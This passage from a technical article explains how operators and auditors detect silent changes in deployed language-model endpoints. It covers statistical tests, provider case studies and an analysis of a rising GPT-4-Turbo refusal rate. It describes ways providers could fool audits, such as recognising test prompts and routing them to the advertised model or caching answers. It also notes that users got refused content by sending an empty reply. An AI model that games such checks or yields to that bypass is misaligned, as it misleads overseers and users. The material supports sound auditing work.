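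On live services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues kept three responses per prompt and used a more cautious rule. Their statistic, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer, averaged over the prompts. The rule flagged a change only if this distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for just as long. With two equally likely answers, the distance averages 0.25 when the model hasn't changed, so chance alone would almost never keep it above 0.5 for four days. However, if the model starts giving only one of those two answers, the distance rises only to about 0.5, so the rule may miss some changes of this kind. Over 23 days it flagged eight of 53 endpoints, and one provider's changelog directly confirmed one of these changes.

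The ties are also less stable than the theory assumes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues attribute them partly to rounding and partly to variation in how servers process requests. If server variation matters, a lasting change in load could change how often each of the two answers appears and raise an alarm even though the model is the same.

Miao and colleagues' 99.5% average is a poor guide to the false alarm rate, because each average covers 15 substitutions and only one unchanged model. Even if the test caught every substitution, the false alarm rate could still be 8%. With honest relays, the mean p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6, which is reassuring because a calibrated test averages 0.5. The Cauchy combination tolerates dependence between prompts, but each chi-squared test still assumes that repeated answers to the same prompt are independent.

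*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accounts for repeated checks. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests and compares the responses with a baseline, using a permutation test that shuffles responses only within each prompt. It converts the test's p-values into *e-values*, which average at most 1 when nothing has changed, like the gambler's wealth behind the time-uniform bands. In controlled trials, the monitor detected changes of model, version, software and numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

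In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at one provider raised an alarm, while checks of the developer's own service raised none. The provider may have kept changing something, or it may have sent requests to a varying mix of machines, so that responses within a check resembled one another more than responses from different checks. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it hard to distinguish a change from constant instability. A permutation test cannot separate the two, but comparing the latest check as a whole with earlier ones can show whether it is unusual for that provider.

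### What counts as a change

A change in users cannot cause an alarm on fixed prompts, but the alarm does not prove that the model's weights have changed. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged another provider in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and tried 26 changes to the settings or system prompt. The test accepted at least 69% of audits with Claude Sonnet 5.5 after minor changes, but at most 1% with DeepSeek Flash after moderate ones, such as a request for answers in a particular format.

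Different tests can therefore give opposite results for the same service. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses rather than the text it writes. Its test accepted seven of nine live endpoints as matching the advertised model, while the rank test accepted two and the character-by-character test only one. The paper suggests that hidden prompts and different templates changed the wording but not the choice of tools. The providers' settings are unknown, so this explanation remains untested.

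The choice of test should depend on which changes matter. A researcher who needs reproducible outputs may want an alarm after any change, including new hardware. The operator in the running example cares more about answer quality and can have the judge grade the responses to the fixed prompts. Log probabilities and multiple-choice answers need no judge, so a change in the judge cannot affect them.

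### A refusal rate that tripled

A change in live scores is hard to interpret. Kireyev reports that, in a sample of WildChat conversations whose first message was at least slightly risky, the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of requests that month and 25.4% in March 2024. The version was pinned, meaning that its exact name in the logs stayed the same. The rise is a Kolmogorov distance of 0.17, almost four times the running example's threshold of 0.045.

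A change in the mix of prompts could produce this rise without any change in the model. Suppose the model always refuses 42% of the riskiest requests, as it did over the whole period, and 5% of the others. The overall rate would rise from 8.4% to 25.4% if the share of the riskiest requests grew from 9% to 55%. A smaller shift would be enough if users began to copy a role-play template that the model refuses nine times out of ten. The template would need to make up only 21% of requests.

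Kireyev attributes the rise to the content and riskiness of the prompts. Adding the date to a statistical model that already used both to predict refusals raised its area under the curve by less than 0.001. If the GPT-4-Turbo version had become stricter towards the same prompts, the date should have improved the predictions more.

The text of a prompt may reveal when someone wrote it. When refused requests were matched with similar answered ones, both requests came from the same month in 85% to 96% of the pairs in the three largest samples. This supports a change in the mix of prompts, but the statistical model could also have picked up a change in GPT-4-Turbo through the prompts' wording. A pinned model name also doesn't rule out changes to the serving system or to hidden instructions. A change in the mix of prompts is the more likely explanation, but the logs are not enough to confirm it.

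The size of the rise does not help either, because different versions of a model can differ by even more. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of the riskiest requests, the November 2023 version 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%. These versions served different users at different times, so the differences may not be entirely due to the models.

Sending the same 500 representative prompts in both months could have provided much better evidence. An unchanged model would have refused about 42 each time. If a change in the model had caused the whole rise, the model would have refused about 127 in March.

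### Behaviour that fixed prompts miss

Test prompts sent in fresh sessions miss any behaviour that depends on earlier turns. In a spot check of WildChat conversations, Kireyev found that GPT-3.5-turbo frequently produced the content it had just refused when users replied to the refusal with an empty message. A test that sends only first messages would count these requests as refused. It would also miss failures that appear only in long conversations, with users' own documents, or when an agent uses tools. Tests that look at a single token miss even more. For example, Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token.

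A fixed set also covers only a small part of what users ask. If privacy rules allow, an operator can draw the test prompts at random from the messages that opened conversations in the reference period. The average change in their scores then estimates how the assistant's behaviour has changed for that earlier mix of opening messages.

Providers may also treat test prompts differently from other traffic. A relay that recognises the five multiple-choice questions could send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. A provider could store its responses and return them whenever the same prompt arrives. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage a provider's reputation if anyone discovered them. Providers can also restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on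 OpenRouter, which prevented single-token requests there.

Natural prompts are harder for a provider to recognise. Zhu and colleagues' test sends each prompt only once, though they have not tried it against a provider that knows the method. An auditor without a local copy of the model can use the paired test described above, collecting one response to each of several thousand ordinary prompts at the start and repeating a different 1,000 of them in each later test. The provider receives each prompt at most twice.

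### Running both monitors

Live scores show what users receive, and fixed prompts help explain why it has changed. The table gives the most likely explanations for each combination of results, assuming both thresholds are calibrated.

| Live scores | Fixed prompts | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Different users or requests, or a change that the fixed prompts do not reach | Compare the mix of prompts and read some low-scoring conversations |
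| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the model, settings or hardware with little effect on live scores so far | Grade full answers and check rare harms separately |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in the service that affects users, or a change in the judge if it grades both | Have the judge regrade items with frozen human labels |
| No alarm | No alarm | No change, or one too small or rare to detect | Continue monitoring |

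When only the live scores raise an alarm, an operator who still has the old model can investigate by sending a sample of recent requests, with their full conversations, to both versions. Any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the assistant or the serving system. If there is none, the alarm most likely reflects a change in traffic. This comparison also tests behaviour that the fixed prompts don't cover. However, the recorded conversations contain users' reactions to the answers they originally received, and the new version's answers might have led the conversations in another direction.

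The two monitors can share one limit on the total probability of a false alarm. If that limit is 5% and each monitor runs 30 daily tests, the Bonferroni correction gives each test a level of 0.083%. The threshold for live scores then rises from 0.062 to 0.065, before any allowance for dependence, and the permutation test needs at least 1,199 reshuffles. The operator can also give fixed prompts a larger share of the 5% if their alarms take less work to investigate.

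An outside auditor can run the fixed prompts without access to users' conversations or identifiers. Publishing the prompts in advance would let the provider recognise them, so the auditor can instead publish the test procedure and a cryptographic hash of the list. The hash does not reveal the prompts. When the auditor later releases the list, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not changed.
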